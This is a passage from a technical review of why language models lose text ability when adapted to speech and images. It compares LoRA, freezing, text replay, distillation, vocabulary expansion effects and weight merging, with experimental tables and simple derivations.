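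A larger module can close much of that gap. Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, worked with Qwen3-0.6B. As a Transformer reads a sequence, every attention layer stores two vectors per position, a key and a value, which later positions consult. This store is the KV cache. Kubo and colleagues trained an "injector" that turns a recording directly into entries in the cache, without passing the sound through the language model at all. They compared it with a frozen model that had only a trained encoder and a thin connector, and with a version whose language model they trained with LoRA:

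| Error rate (%) | Frozen, connector only | Frozen, injector | LoRA on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, clean speech | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Words, harder speech | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Questions about sounds | 62.6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| Recognising the type of place | 52.9 | 41.7 | 32.7 |

The injector was as good as LoRA at speech but clearly worse at recognising places from their sound. It adds about 200 million weights, and the test used only one small language model.

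Unfreezing the language model doesn't always help the new modality either. In *Omni-Embed-Mini*, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) extended text-embedding models, which turn a document into a vector for search, to sound, images and video. They compared keeping the language model frozen with training it using LoRA. In their 0.9-billion-weight system, LoRA raised scores on all five new modalities by 1.1 to 5.7 points but lowered the text search score from 49.6 to 46.4. In the 2.3-billion-weight system, it lowered text search by only 0.7 points, but speech fell by 10.5 points and general audio by 8.4. The researchers suspect that the LoRA updates disturbed the alignment that the rest of the training had built between the modalities.

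Freezing and added layers preserve text performance without merging, but the added layers made SmolLM2-1.7B about a third larger. Merging does not change the language model's size.

### Which layers and neurons text depends on

Full fine-tuning changes all the shared weights, and some of them probably matter more for text than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these weights in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*. They used a speech encoder so that a larger vocabulary could not affect the results, and trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights to answer spoken questions in writing.

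They define the importance of a weight as the change in the model's loss when that weight becomes zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of billions of weights, so they estimate it. For a small change in a weight θ, the loss changes by about the gradient times the change. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −θ, which gives

importance ≈ |gradient × θ|.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01. One pass of ordinary gradient computation over a sample of data gives the score for every weight. The formula is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero can be a large change.

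Wang and colleagues confirmed that the scores identify weights the model can't work without. They switched off 3% of the weights and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On text questions, the 8B model had a perplexity of 3.1. This rose to 3.2 without the least important 3% of weights, 5.5 without a random 3%, and 260,000 without the most important 3%. A perplexity of 260,000 is worse than giving every token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 the same probability.

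Wang and colleagues then added up the importance for text within each layer, before and after full fine-tuning on speech. In the 1B base model, importance peaked in the later middle layers. After training, the peak moved to much earlier layers and was followed by a steep decline. In the 8B model, the peak stayed in the earlier middle layers, but importance fell across the whole network. They call this shift the main mechanism behind the loss of text ability.

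Wang and colleagues' own results count against that. The 1B model had a more severe shift than the 8B model but lost less accuracy. On Llama Questions, a set of factual questions, the 1B model fell from 74.0% to 73.3%, while the 8B model fell from 84.7% to 80.0%. On Web Questions, the 1B model lost 2.4 points and the 8B model lost 3.0. The fall in importance across the 8B model may also have a more ordinary explanation. Wang and colleagues estimated importance on a sample of the training data, and a model that has learned to fit those answers will tend to have smaller gradients on them, which lowers the estimate. The shift accompanies the loss, but nobody has shown that the shift causes it.

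They tested two ways of reducing the shift. The first gives each layer its own learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The rates range from 60% of the normal rate for the layer most important for text to 100% for the least important. The second is LoRA. The table shows the results for the 8B model.

| Percentage correct | Llama Questions, written | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, written | Web Questions, spoken |
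|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 56.3 | 41.7 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |
| LoRA, rank 24 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 40.1 |

Both remedies kept more text ability than full fine-tuning and improved spoken answers. The differences in written answers are small. The Llama Questions scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which fits a test of 300 questions. If so, layer-wise rates preserved four more correct answers than full fine-tuning, and rank-16 LoRA preserved three more. Wang and colleagues didn't try a somewhat lower learning rate in every layer, so it's unclear whether protecting the important layers helped or whether smaller updates anywhere would have done the same.

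Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, included a control for this kind of question, working with images and with single neurons instead of whole layers. A neuron here is one intermediate unit in a layer, together with the weights that feed it and the weights that carry its output back into the main vector. Its importance is the size of its output weights multiplied by its typical activation. They measured this once on 2,048 text prompts and once on 2,048 examples with images. For each layer they then took the smallest group of neurons that made up 80% of the total importance for text, and did the same for images. That sorts the neurons into four roles:

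- Neurons important only for text (about 20%) stay frozen.
- Neurons important only for images (about 20%) train normally.
- Neurons important for both (about 45%) can train, but with a penalty for moving away from their original weights.
- The remaining neurons (about 15%) train normally.

On Qwen3-4B, ordinary image training cut the average of 11 text benchmarks from 49.0 to 43.9. With the four roles, the average was 49.1, and image scores were about the same as with ordinary training (61.05 against 60.98). The four roles also gave better text scores than ordinary training on five other language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Jin and colleagues ran three competing merging methods themselves on the same adapted model, using settings based on the original papers. These recovered only 0.7 to 1.3 of the 5.1 points lost.

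The control assigned neurons their roles at random, keeping the same number in each role. It averaged 50.3 on three text tests, barely above the 49.6 from ordinary training, while the measured roles averaged 54.4. This is causal evidence that, in this set-up, it matters which neurons training leaves alone. The size of the effect is less certain, because about 70% of the gap between random and measured roles comes from bAbI, a set of toy reasoning puzzles on which even the base model scores only 13%. The measured roles beat the random ones by 2.3 points on GSM8K and by 1.2 on the programming test MBPP.

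A neuron that is active on text doesn't necessarily store text knowledge. Jin and colleagues describe the roles they assign to neurons as approximations based on the neurons' responses, not as causal explanations.

### Why LoRA protects text in some experiments and fails in others

Wang and colleagues found that LoRA preserved text ability, but Yano and colleagues found that LoRA destroyed it. The other LoRA experiments help narrow down the reason for the difference.

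| Experiment | Route | LoRA rank | New training data | Text score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Encoder | 16 | Spoken questions with written answers | Web Questions: 58.7 to 56.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, 4B | Encoder | 32 | Questions and instructions about images | 11 tests: 49.0 to 45.8 |
| Kubo and colleagues, 0.6B | Encoder | 16 | 90% transcription | GSM8K: 57.8 to 2.0 |
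| Peng and colleagues, 2.5B | Encoder | 32 | 89% transcription and translation | GSM8K: 24.8 to 2.4 |
| Yano and colleagues, 1.7B | Token | 356 | Transcription only | 8 tests: 69.0 to 33.4 |

The *route* can't be the whole explanation, since two of the collapses happened on the encoder route, where the vocabulary never changed.

*Rank* has some effect on forgetting. A higher rank lets LoRA make a wider range of changes to a matrix, so it restrains training less. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, LoRA at rank 24 did slightly worse on text than full fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues considered their ranks of 144 and 356 generous to LoRA, because they gave it more capacity to learn speech. But these ranks put LoRA at a disadvantage in preserving text ability, because the 660 million trainable weights amount to more than a third of the base model. A low rank isn't enough to prevent forgetting,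 though, since Kubo and colleagues saw a collapse at rank 16.

The kind of training data fits the pattern best. When the task is to answer a spoken question in writing, the right output is close to what a chat model would already write if it read the question, so training should change little about how the model handles text. Transcription trains the model to copy the input and stop, and after millions of examples it may start doing the same with written prompts. However, the experiments compared here also differ in other ways, including model size and learning rate, and no one has changed only the task while holding the rest of a LoRA run fixed.

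The amount of training also matters. Kubo and colleagues trained on about 5 million examples, Yano and colleagues on 48,000 hours of speech, and Wang and colleagues on the opening turns of two dialogue collections, the larger with roughly 400,000 dialogues. In Tan and colleagues' speech experiments, full fine-tuning quickly lowered MMLU scores. LoRA lowered them more slowly, but they kept falling, and the model learned less speech. Even a short run can cause forgetting. Peng and colleagues first trained with the language model frozen, then trained it with LoRA for only 15,000 steps, and MMLU still fell from 35.5% to 25.9%, almost the level of guessing.

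Wang and colleagues' choice of tests also makes their result look milder. They tested only question answering, the task closest to their training data, and no mathematics. In Jin and colleagues' image experiment, LoRA raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 47.8 to 49.7. On MATH-500 it lowered the score from 64.6 to 46.2, below the 50.4 from ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that LoRA protects text ability or that it worsens forgetting, depending on the test.

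Text-only studies also disagree about whether LoRA reduces forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when a model learns code or mathematics. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting from the two methods when a model learns translation. It suggests that LoRA's advantage appears when the new task is far from what the model already does, and that translation is too close. The speech results don't fit this explanation, because LoRA failed most completely on transcription, a task very far from a language model's earlier training.

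### What text replay adds

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of text replay. In both of their main runs, they trained the encoder, the connector and a rank-32 LoRA for 100,000 steps, but one run used only speech data while the other also drew written conversations 15% of the time.

| Percentage correct | Base model | Speech data only | Speech and text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.8 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
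| BBH | 33.2 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| IFEval | 20.9 | 12.9 | 22.4 |
| MMLU | 35.5 | 24.6 | 34.8 |

Including text data in the training mixture prevented nearly all the forgetting and barely affected speech recognition, with an English word error rate of 7.9% with text data and 7.8% without. Since the two runs differed only in the data mixture, replay caused the protection, at least for this model.

Peng and colleagues tested replay under favourable conditions. They tuned the base model for chat themselves and then replayed conversations from the same collection, which a developer who starts from someone else's chat model usually can't do. They avoided Google's own chat version of Gemma because they had no access to its tuning data. The base model is also weak, at 24.8% on GSM8K, so the experiment can't show how well replay protects more advanced reasoning.

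Replay also helped in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where adding text data to full fine-tuning limited the drop on MMLU to about 2 points while speech understanding still improved.

### Forgetting text, and failing to connect speech to it

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, measured lost text ability and a weak link from speech to text separately, by comparing predictions for the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Added up over many texts,

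forgetting = D(base model reading text ‖ adapted model reading text),

misalignment = D(adapted model reading text ‖ adapted model hearing the same words).

These quantities can reveal damage that a multiple-choice test would miss, because they compare all the probabilities and not just the top answer.

The experiments used 30 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on natural speech with a frozen speech encoder and a trainable connector and language model. Each training sequence switched between stretches of text and speech. The versions differed in the amount of training, from 2 to 12 billion tokens, and in the training objective. The ordinary objective trains the model to predict the next word of the transcript. In *distillation*, the frozen base model receives the text, and the adapted model, which receives part of it as speech, learns to reproduce the base model's full set of next-word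 probabilities. The experiments tested five mixes of the two objectives, from all ordinary to all distillation.

Across the 30 models, forgetting predicted 74% of the variation in accuracy on written questions, and misalignment predicted 75% of the variation on spoken ones. After accounting for misalignment, forgetting predicted only another 5% of the variation in spoken accuracy. So in these models, poor answers to spoken questions had more to do with a weak link between sound and text than with lost knowledge. *Understanding the Modality Gap* found a similar pattern, with about two thirds of the drop coming from the switch to speech.

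This part of the study is correlational, and written accuracy varied little. After Cuervo and colleagues accounted for the objective and the amount of training, the remaining variation was only about 0.2 percentage points. None of the models came close to the collapse that Yano and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the training sequences contained a lot of ordinary text, which acted as replay.

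The researchers chose the training objective, so its effect is causal. On natural speech, the ordinary objective caused more forgetting than any amount of distillation. Misalignment also grew as training continued with the ordinary objective, whereas it shrank with distillation. Switching to synthetic speech that covered more topics didn't fix the problems with the ordinary objective, so narrow subject matter can't be the only cause. Forgetting increased slightly with more training under every objective.

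Cuervo and colleagues used these findings to build two larger-scale models, called SALAD. On written versions of six tests, the 3B and 7B models scored 0.5 and 0.9 points higher than their base models. Four speech models from other developers lost between 2.2 and 13.6 points. Distillation alone can't explain these results, because a third of the SALAD training batches were plain text.

In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and Vanschoren (2026) also attribute the forgetting to the training objective. They used LoRA to train Janus-Pro-7B, a model with separate output heads for text and images, on tasks it did badly, such as writing in Welsh. After one run, the abilities they hadn't trained looked intact. After three runs in a row, the model had lost what it had learned in the previous run, and its perplexity on general text was 10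 to 100 times the original model's, or more.

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth didn't prevent the collapse. Colasurdo and colleagues argue that training on one modality constrains only that modality's output head and leaves the other free to drift. When they anchored the other head, the damage to the untrained abilities disappeared, and the model learned the new material just as well. A developer who checks for forgetting only after the first adaptation could therefore miss damage that appears when the next adaptation starts from the same weights.

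## What enlarging the vocabulary does to a trained model

New tokens can't be the only cause of forgetting, since text abilities also collapsed on the encoder route. They could still add to the harm on the token route, because they enter the same softmax as the old tokens. The softmax formula shows how this could happen, and researchers have tested parts of that explanation.

### New tokens take probability from text tokens

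Suppose a developer adds rows for speech tokens to the output head and changes nothing else. At a text position (a place where the next token should be text) the old logits stay the same. Call the sum of their exponentials S, and the same sum over the new tokens N. Text token i used to have the probability exp(z(i)) / S. It now has

exp(z(i)) / (S + N) = (1 − m) × exp(z(i)) / S, where m = N / (S + N).

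If the new tokens have total probability m at a position, every old token's probability shrinks by a factor of 1 − m. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so it rises by −ln(1 − m). If m is 5%, the loss rises by 0.051.

The order of the old tokens does not change, so a model that always outputs its most likely token gives the same answer as before unless a single new token overtakes the best old one. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the letters A to D gives the same score. Random sampling is more likely to produce a different answer. If m is 5% at every position, a 100-token answer has only a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of containing no stray speech token.

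The starting value of m depends on the starting values of the new rows. Ichigo sets each new row to the average of the old ones. An average row produces the average of the old logits, and the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. So with K new rows and V old ones, m starts at no more than K / (V + K). For 4,096 speech tokens and 134,272 old tokens, as in Dynin-Omni, that limit would be about 3%.

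*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a far bigger expansion, in which the vocabulary of a Swiss family of open models grew from 131,072 to 266,440 entries, mostly through added image codes. If the new rows started at the average of the old ones, they could take at most about 51% of the probability. Their actual share should be much smaller on ordinary text, where a few logits are far above the average. Randomly initialized rows have no such limit.

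### Training on speech pushes text rows away

Training then changes the rows themselves. Let h be the final hidden state, the vector that the output head multiplies by each row w(i) to get the logits. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, one training step moves

- the correct token's row by +η × (1 − p(i)) × h,
- every other row j by −η × p(j) × h.

Suppose three text tokens have probabilities of 53%, 20% and 7%, and one speech token has 20%. If the speech token is correct, its row moves towards h by 0.80η, and the text rows move away from h by 0.53η, 0.20η and 0.07η. The movements always add up to zero.

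The combined push on the text rows is therefore proportional to the probability the model gives text at a speech position. Before training on speech, the model might give text tokens 99% of the probability there. Once it has learned that speech comes next, that could fall to 0.1%, making the push about a thousand times weaker, even if the model is still bad at choosing among the speech tokens. So the push on the text rows is strongest early in training.

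Unlike the shrinkage by 1 − m, this can change how the old tokens rank against each other. At a text position with hidden state h′, it changes the logit of token j by −η × p(j) × (h · h′), which differs from token to token. The damage depends on how similar the hidden states at speech and text positions are.

These sizes hold only for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the square of this typical size is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs in the training text, so Adam scales up the steps of rare tokens. Adam may also make the pressure on text rows fade more slowly, since the divisor shrinks along with the gradient.

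Research on text-only models shows that the push can do serious damage. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) split the gradient on the rows of rare tokens into a pull, from positions where the token was correct, and a push, from positions where another token was correct. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with the push from common tokens' positions as without it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses the effect of the push to find tokens that were absent from a model's training data. Their output rows all move away from the model's average output vector and end up pointing in a similar direction. When most targets in a run are speech, text tokens become the rare ones. Text replay supplies the missing pull, which may be part of why it works.

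### What reaches the shared weights

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the output down through the layers, starts with the gradient on h:

gradient on h = A − w(t),

where w(t) is the correct token's row and A is the average of all rows, weighted by their probabilities. Old and new rows both contribute to A. At a text position, the formula splits into two parts:

gradient on h = [A(old) − w(t)] + m × [A(new) − A(old)].

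The first bracket is exactly what the shared weights would receive without the new tokens. The rest comes from the enlarged vocabulary and disappears as m approaches zero.

At speech and image positions, by contrast, the gradient can stay large for the whole run. Once the model knows that an image token comes next, the gradient is A(new) − w(t), which stays large for as long as the model can't tell which image token it will be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to draw pictures from captions. It finished with a loss of 5.8 to 7.4 per image token, depending on the tokenizer, compared with about 2.9 per text token. The error on image tokens flows into the same layers that process text, and would do so even if images had their own output head.

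### Tied rows, markers and endings

Some models tie their embeddings, meaning they use one matrix as both the embedding matrix and the output head. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), a study of how gradients leak private text, derives that the gradient of a tied row is the sum of its input and output gradients. Pushing a text token's row away from speech positions therefore also changes how the model processes that token in a prompt, starting at the first layer.

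The token route also needs markers for the start and end of an image or a recording. If the loss includes the start marker, the model has to predict it at the end of a caption, which is a text position. Training pulls the marker's row towards the hidden states at such positions and pushes the rows of the image codes away. The marker can therefore keep some probability in ordinary text after the image codes have lost theirs.

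The end-of-sequence token, which ends generation, belongs to the original vocabulary, and all modalities usually share it. In Li and colleagues' format, both pictures and captions end with it. A model trained on millions of short transcripts may learn to predict it too early and so cut its written answers short. If this token is only ever the last target and never an input, its row receives only the output gradient, even in a tied model.

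### What masking can undo

To mask the new tokens, a developer sets their logits to minus infinity whenever the output should be text. This makes m zero and restores the original softmax over the old tokens, but it doesn't undo any other changes.

| Effect | Masking after training | Freezing the old token rows | Separate softmax per modality in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens take probability from text | Removes it | No effect | Removes it |
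| Speech or image targets push old output rows away | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Predicting new tokens changes the shared weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training changes the end-of-sequence row | No effect | Prevents it | No effect if the modalities share the token |

*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) illustrates the limits of masking in language models that received sound from one of five encoders and answered six kinds of multiple-choice question. Restricting the output to the answer letters changed accuracy by only 0.23 points on average. The models already produced a letter 98.5% of the time, but it was often the wrong one. Retraining just the output rows of the letters raised accuracy by 30 to 78 points. This shows that a model can rank the allowed answers badly even when it gives almost no probability to other outputs, though the experiment wasn't about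 added tokens.

*OmniMamba* (2025) has separate text and image vocabularies. The system picks the vocabulary for the task, so the model never has to learn which modality comes next. Training was more efficient with this design than in an ablation (a run without this feature). Xu and colleagues give Apertus 1.5 an output head that covers only text, which permanently masks image and audio codes, although those codes were prediction targets early in its further training. The Apertus 1.5 models beat their text-only predecessors on nearly every benchmark, but they were also trained on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens, so the gain doesn't show how much the larger vocabulary hurt performance.

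Separate outputs can make a model worse at the new modality. In *MODUS* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model with a small prediction head for each modality was nearly as good at questions about images as the version with one unified sequence (50.4 against 51.1), but its error in estimating surface orientation was 50.75, compared with 19.92 for the unified version. The heads included several types, one of them for regression, so the comparison is weak evidence about splitting a softmax in two. It also did not cover text abilities.

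### Output classes that are never correct

If competition in the softmax were harmful by itself, adding useless tokens should make a model worse. Murugan tested this in response to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), in which Godey and Artzi argue that the output head is a bottleneck for learning when the vocabulary is large. The error signal has one number per vocabulary token, but the signal that reaches the Transformer layers has only as many numbers as the hidden state. They report that 95% to 99% of the signal's size is lost.

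In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) trained small models on text split into bytes, which gives 256 possible tokens. Some runs had extra output classes that were never the correct answer, but the text, targets, data order and Transformer stayed the same.

| Output classes | Never correct | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 2.259 ± 0.030 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 2.253 ± 0.016 |
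| 4,096 | 3,840 | 2.264 ± 0.011 |

The differences are within the margin of error, as the derivation predicts. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly, so with 4,096 classes the useless ones start with about 94% of it, which raises the initial loss by −ln(1 − 0.94), or about 2.8. But every text position pushes their rows away during training, and afterwards their effect on the loss was too small to measure.

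Murugan also found that the missing part of the error signal still trains the rows of the output head. Removing it from those rows' updates raised the loss by 0.63.

The models were tiny, with 32-dimensional hidden states, and started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities to forget. The extra classes were never correct answers, so they didn't produce the lasting gradient that real speech or image targets send into the shared weights. Speech tokens are also never correct answers in speech recognition when only the transcript counts towards the loss, so the extra rows in the output head should do little harm there after the first steps.

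### Direct measurements with image and speech tokens

Li and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of having image tokens in the vocabulary from the effect of predicting them. They extended Qwen3 models with image vocabularies of 1,024 to 16,384 codes and trained them on up to 60 million samples, of which 6.6 million were plain text. The runs they compared differed only in the image tokenizer, but their loss on held-out text also differed. The loss was lower with a 1,024-code tokenizer than with an 8,192-code tokenizer from the same family. It was also lower (2.873 against 2.883) when the tokenizer's training had tied the codes to the meaning of the picture.

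They then reversed the samples that asked for a picture, putting the image first so that the model only had to predict the caption. The image codes remained in the softmax and still served as inputs, but they were no longer correct answers. The gaps in text loss largely disappeared, which suggests that the interference came from predicting images and not from the number of rows. The effect is small, though, since a difference of 0.01 in loss is about 1% in perplexity. Li and colleagues also compared one image vocabulary with another, and did not measure how far the extended models fell below the original Qwen3 on text benchmarks.

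Larger losses appear in *UGen*. Tang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *UGen*, added 16,384 image codes with random starting rows to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 32,000 text tokens. Their scores are averages over eight text tests:

| Model | Text score |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama before further training | 52.9 |
| Further training on text only | 48.8 |
| Joint training on text and images | 42.1 |
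| Joint training, image codes introduced gradually | 46.1 |

The text-only run is the right comparison because it shows that 4.1 points of the drop have nothing to do with images. Joint training lowered the score by another 6.7 points. Tang and colleagues recovered 4.0 of those 6.7 points by introducing the codes gradually. They first replaced all the codes with one mask token, then unmasked one randomly chosen code at fixed intervals during training. A possible reason this helped, based on the derivation, is that the model can learn where images begin and end with a single extra token, while the number of codes it must choose among grows slowly into the thousands.

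Tang and colleagues also report that perplexity rises with the size of the image vocabulary, which they take as a sign of interference. This is weak evidence if image tokens count towards the perplexity, because a larger codebook gives the model more options, and perplexity would rise even if the model's text skills were perfect.

Larger models seem to lose less of their text ability when they learn images. *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added 8,192 image tokens to language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. At each size, one version was trained on 30 million text samples and another on the same text plus 30 million image samples. The mixed version did worse on five language tests at small sizes, and the gap faded as the models grew. This is better evidence that larger size protects text ability than the comparisons of released Qwen2 models, because both versions started from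 the same weights and saw the same text. However, the experiment covered only training in which half of the samples were plain text, and it tested common sense, simple science and reading, but not mathematics or programming.

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) measured the probability m for speech in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, trained on sequences mixing spoken and written words. They applied the output head to the hidden state after every layer, then added up the probability of speech tokens and of text tokens separately. When the input was text, the probability stayed on text tokens at every layer. So after training, the speech vocabulary takes little probability from the model's text predictions, as the derivation would predict.

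When the input was speech, layers 0 to 2 favoured speech tokens, layers 2 to 25 favoured text tokens, and the last layers favoured speech tokens again. Sternberg and colleagues could often read the written form of the spoken word from the middle layers, although the model had never trained on transcription. Speech therefore passes through the layers that handle text, and its gradients reach them. Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether this had reduced the model's text ability.

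### Chameleon and runaway logits

Researchers first noticed competition in a shared softmax because it made training unstable. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, learned text and images from scratch with one vocabulary and one loss. According to the survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), training diverged after about 20% of the run unless the developers used QK-norm, which rescales the query and key vectors that attention compares. Chameleon also needed a penalty called z-loss.

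Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from growing. With two modalities, training can raise the logits of one to increase its probability, then raise the logits of the other in response. Z-loss discourages this growth by adding 10⁻⁵ × (ln Z)² to the loss, where Z is the denominator of the softmax. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, ln Z is 2.4. Adding 10 to each logit raises ln Z to 12.4 and makes the penalty more than 26 times as large.

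When Wu and colleagues extended finished models, they met a milder form of the problem. Models with 7 billion parameters or more had sudden jumps in the loss early in training, when the pressure on the old rows should be strongest, so the researchers limited the size of each update and added a variant of z-loss. Text-only models can need z-loss too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open text model, describes using it with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ for stability. Chameleon started from random weights, so its problems are evidence about unstable training, not forgetting.

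### Training only the new rows

Most research on protecting a model while its vocabulary grows has added words rather than speech or images. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) froze everything except the rows of the new tokens. In one test, they taught a Llama 3.2 model that an unused token means multiplication, using 1,000 examples and training only 3,072 numbers. The model got 81.4% of multiplication problems right and still solved every addition problem. After full fine-tuning on the same examples, it got 77.2% right but could no longer add, usually giving the product instead of the sum.

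They also added 100 invented words to seven models and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The loss rose by between 0.51 and 11.59 after full fine-tuning, and by 0.00 after training only the rows for the new words. When all the old weights are frozen, the loss can rise only because the new words receive some of the probability, and a rise that rounds to 0.00 means they received less than 0.5% on average.

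The comparison favors the method because the full fine-tuning was unusually destructive. One Qwen2.5 model ended with a loss of 14.3 on Wikipedia, which is worse than giving each of its roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability. Pethkar and colleagues' theoretical guarantee of no forgetting also rests on assumptions that don't fit speech. Their theory assumes that new tokens never follow one another, but speech tokens nearly always do. An invented word can also borrow the meaning of existing words, but a speech unit lasting a twenty-fifth of a second has no written equivalent. This is probably why Yano and colleagues had to add new layers as well as freeze the old embedding rows.

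### Starting values for the new rows

Better initial embeddings for new tokens can shorten the early phase in which those tokens disturb the old ones. Linder (2025), in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, set the new embedding rows by distillation, giving the original model a text in its old tokens and the extended model the same text in the new ones. Models initialized this way did better on about 2,000 programming tasks than models whose new rows were trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

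Linder initialized each new token's row in the output head by copying the row of the token's first piece, so "numpy" starts with the row for "num". The two tokens then have the same logit. If "num" had a probability of 50% before the copy, each now gets 33%, which raises the loss on "num" by 0.41 until training separates them.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to initialize the rows for new words in 14 languages, again with text only. The simplest were to draw random values with the same average and spread as the old rows, or to average the rows of a word's old pieces. Another method takes the hidden state at the layer where the model has assembled the pieces into a word and converts it into a row. It beat the simpler methods by about 20 points for several languages in non-Latin scripts.

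Codes for speech and images have no spelling, so they have no old pieces to copy, average or distil from. Developers on the token route have simpler choices, such as Ichigo's average row or Li and colleagues' random rows that match the old rows' mean and covariance. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* reuses the rows of the rarest text tokens. Those tokens already have very little probability in ordinary text, so m starts close to zero.

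## Why averaging two sets of weights can restore lost abilities

Training on a new modality moves the shared weights away from their old values, and merging with the base model moves them part of the way back. Moving halfway back can undo much more than half of the damage and lose much less than half of what the model learned, because a loss rises slowly near its minimum and faster further away.

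### Half the distance, a quarter of the damage

If training shifts a weight by a distance d, merging with ratio α leaves it αd from its value in the base model and (1 − α)d from its value in the adapted model.

Long training on text leaves the base model near a minimum of its text loss, where the slope is almost zero. Around such a point the loss looks like the bottom of a bowl, and it rises with the square of the distance:

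old-task damage ≈ ½ × a × (αd)².

The number a is the *curvature* of the old-task loss, or how steeply the sides of the bowl rise. The adapted model sits near a minimum of the loss on the new modality, so stepping back from it leaves

new-task gap ≈ ½ × b × ((1 − α)d)²,

where b is the curvature of the new-task loss. Compared with the adapted model, the merge leaves a share α² of the damage. Compared with the base model, it leaves a share (1 − α)² of the gap.

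| Merging ratio α | Old-task damage undone | New-task gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 96% |

At α = 0.4, which Kim and colleagues used for the shared weights of Dynin-Omni, the merge undoes 84% of the increase in loss on the old tasks and keeps 64% of the reduction in loss on the new ones. Benchmark scores need not change by the same percentages. These figures hold for a network of any size merged with a single ratio, as long as both losses follow a parabola along the straight line between the two models.

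### The best ratio for one weight and for many

The sum of damage and gap is smallest where its slope with respect to α is zero:

a × α × d² − b × (1 − α) × d² = 0, which gives α = b / (a + b).

The distance d cancels, so the best ratio depends only on the two curvatures. If the text loss curves ten times as sharply as the new-task loss, the best ratio is 1/11, or about 0.09. A developer who cares twice as much about text as about the new modality can double the text curvature a in the formula.

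A merge usually applies one ratio to many weights. If the weights don't interact, the best single ratio is the sum of b × d² over all weights, divided by the sum of (a + b) × d². *BECAME* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula that includes the interactions, for image classifiers that learn several tasks in a row.

Using a single merging ratio for every weight can be a poor compromise. Suppose a model has two weights, and training shifted each by 1. The text loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, so text performance depends heavily on the first and hardly at all on the second. The new-task loss has curvature 1 along both.

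| Model | Ratio for weight 1 | Ratio for weight 2 | Old-task damage | New-task gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapted model | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Best single ratio | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.835 |
| Best ratio for each weight | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The plain average is much better than the adapted model but worse than the base model, as is any single ratio for both weights above about 0.33 in this example. The best single ratio has to protect weight 1, so it discards most of what weight 2 learned, even though nearly all of that could have been kept without harming text performance much. This is the argument for selective merging, though it requires good estimates of the curvatures, which are hard to get for billions of weights.

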